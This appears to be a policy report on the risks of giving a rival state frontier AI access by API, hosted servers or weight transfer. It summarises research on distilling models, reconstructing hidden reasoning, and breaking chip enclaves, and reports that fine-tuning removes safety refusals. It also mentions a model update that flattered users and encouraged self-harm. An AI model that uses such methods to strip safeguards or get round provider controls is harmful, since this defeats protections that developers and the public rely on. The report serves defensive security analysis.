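Examples of tasks that take hours or days are expensive to collect. CNAS contrasts problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve with problems that take 10 million. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 100,000 short examples would cost $10,000 and 100,000 long ones would cost $10 million. A government could afford either, but the long examples would total a trillion tokens, and the supplier would probably notice. The rival would also need simulated workplaces to train its student model in,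 which the teacher model's transcripts do not include.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that distilled models often lose their teachers' safety training. A leading state that offers API access partly to spread safe habits could therefore end up with a rival that has copied its model's abilities without its refusals.

Querying a model does not reveal its weights, with one small exception. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. A model's last layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is much larger than h, the scores from different questions vary in only h independent directions. By collecting enough scores, the researchers could work out h and then the layer, up to a mathematical transformation. The attack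 relied on API features that exposed token probabilities, which OpenAI and Google later restricted. It does not recover the many earlier layers, which hold most of a model's ability.

### Hiding the reasoning

The large American companies now show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether summaries prevent copying. They put 10,000 public questions to an open model whose reasoning is visible and had another model summarise the traces in the style of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They then trained an "inversion" model to reconstruct the full traces from the summaries and answers. They gave this model GPT-5.4 mini's real summaries and answers to 10,000 other questions, and trained student models on the reconstructed traces.

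A student with 8 billion weights scored 52.4% on MATH500 after this training, compared with 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers alone. Some of that gain may have come from R1, since the inversion model had learned from R1's traces. A second test isolates GPT-5.4 mini's contribution better, because the inversion model in that test learned from a weak model with 1.5 billion weights. Students trained on the reconstructed traces scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam problems, compared with 19.7% for students trained on the weak model's own reasoning.

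Javaheri and colleagues needed even less effort. They asked a small off-the-shelf model with no special training to expand the summaries. In a test with open models, a student trained on the expanded traces at first did worse than one trained on the originals, but the gap essentially disappeared after reinforcement learning. The expanded traces also worked about as well as the full hidden traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had extracted by a separate attack. They did not attack the companies' strongest models, partly for safety reasons.

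Anthropic's own tests look better for the defence. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, the company summarises both Claude Fable 5's reasoning and the comments it writes between steps of a long task. To test these defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models, the "students", on transcripts from real use. With the defences on, the students gained clearly less in coding and cyber-offence, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate circumvention. Javaheri and colleagues point out that the company measured the students straight after distillation, without the reinforcement learning that a capable rival would add.

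Showing summaries instead of a model's full reasoning gives honest users less insight into how it reached its answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this loss to prevent distillation. The loss would matter more to a foreign government that wanted to check the model's advice for bias.

### Spoiling the data

Other defences leave the reasoning visible but make it less useful for training another model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known one. As the teacher model generates text, software estimates how much each possible next token would help a typical student model learn, and steers the teacher away from the most helpful ones. The method aims to keep the teacher's answers correct.

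Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (*The Distillation Game*, 2026) tested this method against two kinds of student. One gave every trace equal weight, as in earlier evaluations, and the other gave more weight to traces that improved its performance. They also tested their own defence, which needs less computation and blends the teacher's token probabilities with those of a small model. The results below come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

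| Defence | Teacher's score | Student that weights all traces equally | Student that favours useful traces | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Blending with a small model | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Against the more selective student, antidistillation sampling reduced copying by only about 5 points, while honest users got answers that were 5 points less accurate and waited nearly three times as long. It can also damage the traces. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher using it sometimes reasoned in another language when answering an English question.

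Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues applied the defence at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, students almost completely caught up with an unaffected student after reinforcement learning. The highest strength did lasting harm to the student, but only because it had ruined the teacher's performance. The researchers consider even a 10% loss too high for a commercial service.

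### Limits and detection

None of these experiments directly tested a limit on the number of questions, but the sizes of their datasets suggest what kinds of copying one might prevent. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. A ministry with 10,000 staff who each ask 20 questions a day, at 1,000 tokens per answer, would receive 200 million tokens a day and reach 4 billion after 20 working days. A cap set for ordinary office use would therefore allow a dataset the size of DeepSeek's, and the ministry could collect the 1,000 examples behind s1 in a few minutes. But the trillion tokens in the earlier example of long tasks would take 5,000 working days, or about 20 years. A cap is therefore most effective against copying a model's ability to do long tasks, unless the contract also covers programming agents, which use far more tokens than office staff.

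Companies can also look for suspicious requests. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that when a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over and the user is told. Together, the classifiers triggered this switch in fewer than 5% of sessions. There is no separate figure for distillation, or for how many of the flagged sessions were innocent.

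A second safeguard, invisible to users, would make the model less effective at some work on building competing frontier models, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by the developer Simon Willison. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Few governments would want to depend on a service that could give them worse answers without notice.

A provider can rarely tell the purpose of a single question, since a mathematician and a rival laboratory may both ask for the same proof. Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend looking for patterns across many requests. So far, companies seem to find such patterns mainly after the copying has taken place, partly because the distillers they accuse spread questions over many accounts. Under an agreement to give a state access, detection would be easier if all the state's traffic came through known accounts, but confidentiality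 would make it harder. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service promises not to pass users' questions and answers to the companies whose models it hosts. A foreign ministry would probably demand at least that much.

### Which terms of an offer matter most

The number and kind of questions a recipient can ask probably matter more than whether it can see the model's reasoning. Showing only summaries of the reasoning makes copying harder, but a laboratory that can run reinforcement learning seems able to recover most of what the summaries leave out. Even hiding the reasoning completely would not stop a recipient from using the model to clean data or grade a student model's answers. A leader can limit leakage more by restricting bulk use and long automated tasks, and by keeping the right to examine traffic across accounts, but these restrictions also remove much of the offer's value.

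Fine-tuning rights carry a risk that these studies did not measure. In a typical fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them and keeps the weights. A recipient could use this to make its copy write out its full reasoning in its answers, which would get around the summaries. Smaller freedoms already change how well defences work. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a defence by how many questions an attacker can ask and what the interface allows, and compares a plain API with one that lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer. Until somebody tests its defences against distillation with fine-tuning allowed, a leader that grants it should assume they will be weaker.

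Offering an older model may reduce leakage less than its age suggests. Lambert reports that developers of open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that smaller ones often work better. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that a teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse for reasons nobody understands. That leakage matters less if the rival can already download equally good open models.

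These experiments don't establish how many months of progress a rival would gain by copying a model it was actually offered. The largest student had 70 billion weights, a fortieth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and most of the tests of defences used students with 8 billion or fewer. A larger student could gain more, because it can absorb more from each answer, or it could gain less. Small students start far below their teachers, so almost any competent reasoning helps them. A rival seven months behind the leader already has most of the teacher's abilities and can generate good training data itself, so the teacher's answers might help it less.

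The tests are also weighted towards mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Some results are specific to one family of models. Zhang and colleagues found that their Qwen student's score on MATH500 fell from 71.2% to 61% after training on R1's answers alone, apparently because Qwen's developers had already tuned the model for that test.

Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training a Chinese frontier model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and outside researchers have neither the base model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a company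 short of chips concentrating on the most profitable skills.

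## Hosted deployment: who holds the keys and whether the weights stay secret

A recipient that hosts a model in its own territory can collect the model's answers for distillation, as it could through an API. It also has the weights within physical reach, and if it copied them, it would no longer need the leader's service. Whether it can copy them depends on who runs the site and how well the chips protect the weights from the chips' owners.

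### From a local cloud region to a sealed server

American companies sell several kinds of "sovereign" service to governments that want AI on their own territory. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), sorts the cloud companies' services by who operates the data centre and whether it stays connected to the supplier.

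In a local cloud region, the foreign company owns and runs everything. Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw them at any time, which makes their stored data unreadable to Microsoft. But those keys give customers no control over the model weights, because the supplier holds the keys to the weights. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that American law still applies to these clouds.

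A local trustee is a domestic company that runs the supplier's technology and controls administrative access to it. In France, S3NS, majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud based on Google's technology, and the joint venture Bleu does the same with Microsoft's. OpenAI for Germany follows this pattern. The German software company SAP (2025) announced that its subsidiary Delos Cloud would host OpenAI's models on Microsoft technology for public-sector employees, with a launch planned for 2026. A trustee can shield data from foreign investigators, but it still needs the supplier's new versions and security fixes.

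By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had counted 18 initiatives under OpenAI for Countries. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and six concerned only education. The first Stargate site abroad is a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the company developed it in close coordination with the American government. Partner countries can't inspect or modify the underlying systems.

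Some customers want no connection to the supplier. Microsoft (2026) offers a Sovereign Private Cloud that can run fully disconnected, with the management software on the customer's premises. ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials* reports that only "qualified customers" can run large models on it. Google sells its Gemini models for use on customers' premises in two versions, one connected and one air-gapped (with no link to outside networks). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that early users include several Singaporean government agencies. In April 2026, the American cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on a single sealed server with eight Nvidia chips. Cirrascale or the customer, rather than Google, owns the hardware.

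| Arrangement | Who owns or runs the site | Who holds the keys | Who ships updates | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local cloud region (Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud) | Microsoft | The customer can hold those to its data; the supplier holds those to the weights | Microsoft | Microsoft, if it chooses or an American order compels it |
| Local trustee (S3NS, Bleu, OpenAI for Germany) | A domestic company | The trustee controls administrative access; its contract decides whether that includes the weights | The American supplier, through the trustee | The trustee at once; the supplier by ending support |
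| OpenAI for Countries data centre | OpenAI's local and commercial partners | OpenAI keeps control of the models | OpenAI | OpenAI; the host by cutting power |
| Google's connected server | The customer | Google's sealed software keeps the weights from the customer | Google | Google within about half an hour; the customer by unplugging it |
| Air-gapped Gemini server | The customer or Cirrascale | The sealed server keeps the weights from both | Google over a brief private link, or Cirrascale by swapping the server | Whoever runs the site; Google only by limits it set beforehand |
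| Microsoft's disconnected cloud | The customer | The customer for its data; for the weights, it depends on the model's licence | Microsoft supplies them and the customer installs them | The customer |

### How a locked model runs on someone else's machine

Encryption protects a file in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing, the technique behind Google's sealed servers, confines the decrypted weights to an enclave, or protected area, of the chip and its memory. The aim, as Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes it, is to keep data secret even from someone who has full control of the machine's software. A company could use it to run a model in six steps:

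1. The company encrypts the weights and sends the file to the site. The file is useless without the key.
2. The server opens a protected area. The processor encrypts this area's memory with a key that it keeps from the operating system, so an administrator who looks inside sees only scrambled data.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area. Changing one character of the software changes the fingerprint.
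4. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer, and sends the signed report to the company. This is remote attestation.
5. The company checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of its approved software. If both are right, it sends the decryption key through a channel that ends inside the protected area.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and loads them into the AI chips' protected memory. Users can send questions and receive answers, but nobody at the site can read the weights.

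The company therefore has to trust the chipmaker and its own software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. Approved software with a flaw that leaks the weights will still pass the check.

The company can keep the power to stop the service by making permission to run the model expire unless the company renews it. Google Cloud does this with its connected server, which regularly exchanges a signal with Google. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the protected software shuts down until the signal resumes. The customer must buy hardware to Google's exact specification, give Google the hardware's identification numbers, have a Google technician install the software and subscribe to an Intel attestation service. A government using this server could therefore lose access to the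 model because of a decision by Google, a problem at Intel or a cut cable.

If each permission lasts T days and the leader decides at a random moment to stop renewing it, the model keeps running for T/2 days on average and T days at most. A short T lets the leader shut the model down quickly, but a network fault that outlasts the permission also shuts it down. A site without a network connection would need a long T, because somebody would have to deliver each renewal by hand. It would also need a clock inside the protected area that the recipient could not set back.

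The chief executive of Cirrascale, which sells the server, described further safeguards in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). According to the company, the model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. The company also says that if someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and records the violation, and the customer must send it back before using it again.

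### What physical attacks have shown

In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that confidential computing can fail against someone with physical access to the machine. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked on the current type. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that they extracted secret keys even from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. TEE.fail defeated Intel's and AMD's protected areas, and through them Nvidia's protection for AI chips.

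Some of these keys sign attestation reports. Their loss undermines the fifth step above, because the company can no longer tell a protected machine from an unprotected one and may send the decryption key to a computer the recipient can read freely.

Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation processors among those affected. Google's certified server uses a fifth-generation processor and Intel's attestation. The researchers' results concern the chips, and Google's finished product may have additional safeguards. Still, the results are a reason to doubt VentureBeat's statement that even physical possession of Cirrascale's server doesn't give access to the weights.

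Intel and AMD responded that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. That is reasonable for their usual customers. A bank that rents computers from a cloud company worries about hackers and dishonest administrators, but it can assume that the company won't attack its own hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes this as trusting the company as a physical host while distrusting it as an operator of software. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that cloud companies have a reputation to lose. A rival state that hosts a frontier model has an incentive to attack the hardware, so the leader can't rely on the assumption that makes confidential computing work for a bank.

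### How much security a hosted site would need

The standard scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. They interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop.

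| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs; an ordinary cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers; guards at the data centre |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and dishonest employees | Guards who do not work for the building's owner; no outside service with access to the weights |
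| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when in production use; eight independent layers |

A site that the recipient owns and guards already violates a requirement of SL3, which is two levels below the security needed against a determined state. RAND also assumed that the attacker would be a foreign state working in secret. It warned that a company would find it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A model hosted by a rival is in that situation.

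Limits on outgoing data would help less at a hosted site than in a laboratory. For staff who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests letting out less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes, that is about 43 megabytes a day. The ministry of 10,000 people in the earlier example receives 200 million tokens a day, or roughly 800 megabytes of text. If the limit were high enough for that ministry, hackers who took over the serving software could copy out the whole file in a little over five years. RAND advises assuming that a useful copy could be at least ten times smaller, which shortens this to about six months.

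In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and confidential computing not yet ready to protect weights in practice. Google has since begun selling Gemini on servers that use confidential computing, but SL5 remains a plan. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft by a task force with advisers from the leading AI companies, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in enclosures on a network with no outside connections. It covers a company's own research and internal use, but not a service for a foreign government's ministries.

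The companies are not at that level. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3 and cites a reported breach in April 2026, in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. An Anthropic security standard quoted by AI Lab Watch explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company specifically. If companies can't promise to keep a determined state out of their own buildings, they can hardly promise to keep the weights secret in a building that the state owns.

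Hosting can also expose knowledge that is not in the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to training methods and design know-how, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Engineers who travel to a rival's data centre to install and repair the system would create many opportunities for such leaks.

### A thief who owns the building

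A state that owns the building can work in private for months to get the weights, while a criminal has to get past the guards, work quickly and leave without being caught. The state can order local staff to help and keep quiet, or report a server as broken while its engineers study it. It can also buy the same model of server on the open market and practise on that first.

Self-destructing servers make failure costly, but a state can afford some failures. Suppose a site has 20 sealed servers with the same weights in each. Each attempt to open one has a 5% chance of success, and a failed attempt wipes and disables the machine. If the state tries all 20, its chance of getting the weights is

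1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

At the earlier price of $25,000 a chip, the 160 chips in those servers would cost $4 million. If the contract instead required the state to return every disabled server, and the leader ended the deal after the second, the state's chance of success would fall to about 10%. These odds are invented, and in practice they would improve with each attempt as the engineers learned. The state's chance depends heavily on how well the leader can count and inspect the machines. At an air-gapped site, the leader would find out about a disabled server only if its inspectors could visit.

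Once the recipient expects to be cut off, it also has little reason not to try stealing the weights. Before then, it would risk losing the service by trying. The machines are still in its building, so the leader needs protection that holds even after the agreement collapses. Existing sites aren't a test of this, because their hosts are allies and customers who want the supplier's next model.

### Proposals for closing the gap

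Some proposals change the chips and others check where the machine is.

| Proposal | How far along it is | Would it help if a rival owns the building? |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned memory protection in the main processor | Needs new processors | Yes, against the attacks of 2025 |
| AI chips that protect their own memory without relying on the main processor | A research design from 2024; Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the processor | Partly, because it removes one target |
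| Tamper protection around AI chips and their memory | A requirement in the draft SL5 standard | Yes, if it withstands a state laboratory |
| Security modules built specially for running AI models | RAND recommended developing them in 2024 | Possibly |
| Proof that a machine is in a trusted company's data centre | Published protocols | No, because the host is the party under suspicion |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the flaw behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM is in the hardware, so a software update can't fully remove it. It proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines until the hardware is fixed. *Proof of Cloud* combines the chip's attestation with a signed statement from the cloud company that the machine is on its premises. Both would be useful for a model in a well-guarded data centre in an allied country. At a rival's site, the leader would need someone other than the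 rival to vouch for the machines.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, and that AI companies must influence chip designs early because they can't do so later. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls for a national effort to reach SL5. Even if these efforts succeed on schedule, the first suitable chips would arrive only towards the end of the decade. A leader that wants to host a model before then must do so without them.

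The supplier could post its own guards and technicians at the site, much as the United States keeps custody of the nuclear weapons it stations in allied countries. The recipient could then reach the machines only by overpowering or deceiving the guards, which would make secret theft much harder. However, few rivals would accept a foreign guard force around a building that their ministries depend on. A data centre in a third country that both states trust would avoid that problem, but the recipient would lose physical control of its data.

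### What the recipient gains and the leader risks

A hosted deployment gives the recipient more autonomy than API access, mainly through greater privacy. An air-gapped deployment also offers continuity, because the model keeps working if the network connection is cut or relations break down. In either case, the recipient can't examine the model for hidden behaviour, remove its restrictions or train it freely. Fortune (2025) quotes the technology chief of G42, OpenAI's partner in Abu Dhabi, as saying that "this is probably as sovereign as it will get". Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that disconnected systems are fully independent, since European defence agencies that use American clouds may still be exposed to a "kill switch".

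Air-gapping makes leakage through distillation worse because the company can't see the traffic, so it can't look for suspicious patterns or close accounts. The number of servers then becomes the main limit on how many tokens the rival can collect. Assuming one server writes 5,000 tokens a second, it would take about nine days to produce the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for distilling R1. The trillion tokens in the earlier example of long tasks would take one server more than six years, but 100 servers could write them in just over three weeks. A leader that hosts a model for a rival should therefore ration hardware as carefully as an API provider rations requests. Cirrascale already offers unlimited use of a server for a flat price, which suits a bank, but a leader shouldn't offer a rival those terms.

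How quickly the leader can revoke a hosted model depends on whether the server is connected. Google can stop its connected server within about an hour. The leader can't stop an air-gapped server remotely, so it can revoke the model only through an expiry date set before delivery. With 90-day licences, the recipient would keep the model for an average of 45 days after the leader decided to revoke it. Without an expiry date, the leader can withhold the next version and wait for the old one to lose its value. The protected area that the physical attacks defeated also enforces the expiry date, so a recipient that extracts the weights can ignore it.

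The safety margin depends most on which model the leader hosts, because theft of the weights would reduce the margin as much as transferring them. If the lead is seven months and the reserve is three, theft of the newest model would leave a margin of minus three months. Theft of a model four months behind the newest would leave a margin of one month, and before any theft the recipient would be using a model three months better than its own best. Google's connected server is similar in that it offers Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model from 2025. Cirrascale's chief executive, by contrast, says his customers get "full blown Gemini".

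Chip protection can be useful even if it only delays a theft, because the hosted model falls behind the leader's newest one in the meantime. If the leader hosts its newest model, keeps advancing and sends no updates, a theft that takes three months yields a model that is three months old. With the same reserve, the margin is then zero instead of minus three months. Each update puts the newest weights back within the rival's reach, so the hosted model's age starts again from zero. The delay doesn't help if the leader has stopped developing stronger models, because the hosted model then stops falling behind. A leader that hosts its best model for a rival and then uses its lead to pause development would therefore depend entirely on the protections to keep the weights secret.

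## Experiments on what survives once weights are handed over

A weight transfer gives the recipient a copy of the weights that the leader can't take back, which is also what a thief would get from a hosted site. The leader can train restrictions into the weights beforehand and hope that the copy soon goes out of date.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

Every copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. At one gigabyte per second, a recipient could duplicate Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights in 26 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

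If the recipient promises to delete the model when the agreement ends, inspectors cannot confirm that it has deleted every copy. They can watch technicians wipe every disk in the data centre, but unlike a state that has returned a leased aircraft, the recipient may still have a copy in a safe. While that copy is unused, it produces no heat, network traffic or other sign that inspectors could detect.

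Open weights have "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put it in *Beyond the Binary*. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it later released that model's weights, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

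A transfer to one state would start with fewer copies than a public release, and the recipient would have its own reasons to guard them. But the leader couldn't count the copies or see who had them, and a contract would be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited such use.

The leader could at least try to trace copies. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, distinctive patterns that a developer builds into a model's weights or behaviour, and statistical tests of whether two models have a common ancestor. If each recipient got a differently marked copy, the leader could tell who had passed one on. This might discourage a recipient from sharing the model, but only if the leader expected to find the shared copy. Developers still struggle to make watermarks that are both hard to notice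 and hard to remove.

### What else comes with the file

The recipient can query the model as much as its chips allow, with no account to suspend and no classifier to flag its requests. The recipient also sees the full token probabilities, which help with distillation. It can fine-tune the model however it likes or use it as the starting point for its next one. The weight file also reveals the model's design, such as the number of layers and how they connect.

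In *Geopolitical Considerations*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considers what hostile states gain from open American weights. They can put the time and money they save on training into applications. They can run the model where networks are poor, as in military operations, and American developers can't see how they use it. NTIA also cites a submission by the Center for a New American Security, which said that leading Chinese laboratories had used the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models that performed about as well. Meta had published papers on that training process, but a leader could hand over weights without doing so. NTIA acknowledges that nobody knows how much open weights add to what these states could do without them.

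The training data, the training code and the experience of the engineers aren't in the file.

### Training a model to stop refusing

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the relevant knowledge. That knowledge stays in the weights, so more training can make the model answer such requests again.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI simulated what a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time could do with the model's weights (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and a web browser. It improved, but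 it did worse than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, on all but one of the company's biology tests. It also remained below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. That conclusion relied on the model's limited ability, because its refusals had already failed. By then OpenAI was treating a stronger closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the same exercise on a frontier model would have been less reassuring. Hundreds of gpt-oss versions without safeguards have appeared since the release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

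Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, which simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks work less well. Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

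In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared defences under the same conditions by trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had extra defences. For each combination of model and attack, they searched for the settings that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general test by more than 10%. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered dangerous requests. Every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it.

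TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended, but it also cut the model's accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Larger models were no safer. After fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples, one with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 and one with 70 billion scored 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, so a recipient that fine-tunes a model on its ministries' archives could weaken its safeguards by accident.

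### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests, but scored no better than chance on one version of a test about biological threats.

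The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on this subject, using 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. These models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. But they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, and no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the model did as well as one trained on unfiltered data with about a 30th of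 the compute.

But 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that such an attack on a Deep Ignorance model would cost about $50 in chip time if the attacker already had the data. The paper's own experiments used models with up to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored performance on the two tasks tested, at a cost of at most about $80. The cost rose with model size, but even a thousandfold increase for a frontier model would bring it to only about $80,000.

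In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the filtering used for the Deep Ignorance models may add little or no resistance to tampering. They rescaled some of the filtered model's weights, which left all its answers unchanged but altered how it responded to training. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the rescaled model got 69.3% of its training questions right, compared with 58.5% for the filtered model without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. The results don't fully support their conclusion, because on new questions the rescaled model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. With only three runs of each, the size of that gap is uncertain.

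A rival state has its own biologists, textbooks and laboratories, so it can supply what filtering removed. Filtering protects better against a small group that obtains the weights from the recipient and lacks that expertise. It is also poorly suited to removing the skills that matter most between rivals. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can remove dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attack and defence are in cybersecurity. The ability to do AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, and a model without those skills would be of little use to the recipient.

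### How fast a copy ages

The leader may be able to accept a permanent copy if the copy soon stops mattering. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers also related a model's capability C to the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how many minutes they take a person:

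task length = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

At this pace, a year after a transfer, the newest model could complete tasks about 7.6 times as long as the transferred copy could (e^(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6).

Ho and colleagues also estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so training an equally good model takes a sixth of the compute after one year and a 36th after two. If the original model's compute cost $360 million, an equivalent would cost $60 million a year later and $10 million the year after, at constant chip prices. The transfer therefore saves the rival less each year compared with training its own model.

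Let L again be the lead before the transfer. Suppose the leader hands over its newest weights once, and both states then continue at the same pace. The copy is the rival's best model until the rival's own programme catches up with it, so t months after the transfer the lead is

lead(t) = t until t = L, and L from then on

With a lead of seven months and a reserve of three, the safety margin is minus three months on the day of the transfer. It rises to zero by month three and returns to its original four months by month seven. On these assumptions, the transfer reduces the lead only temporarily, even though the recipient keeps the copy permanently.

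The recipient gets no updates unless the leader sends them, but it can use better tools and cheap further training, like that in the s1 experiment, to keep its model from falling behind the leader's as quickly. The model also stops falling behind if the leader pauses development, as would a model stolen from a hosted site.

A model's ageing also does little to prevent misuse. A model that can help someone attack a power grid today will still be able to in 2030. Better defences might make it less dangerous by then if someone builds them.

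### Chips limit how widely a state can use the model

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on AI and software security, points out that users who run open-weight models themselves avoid API fees but have to pay for compute, engineering, maintenance and testing.

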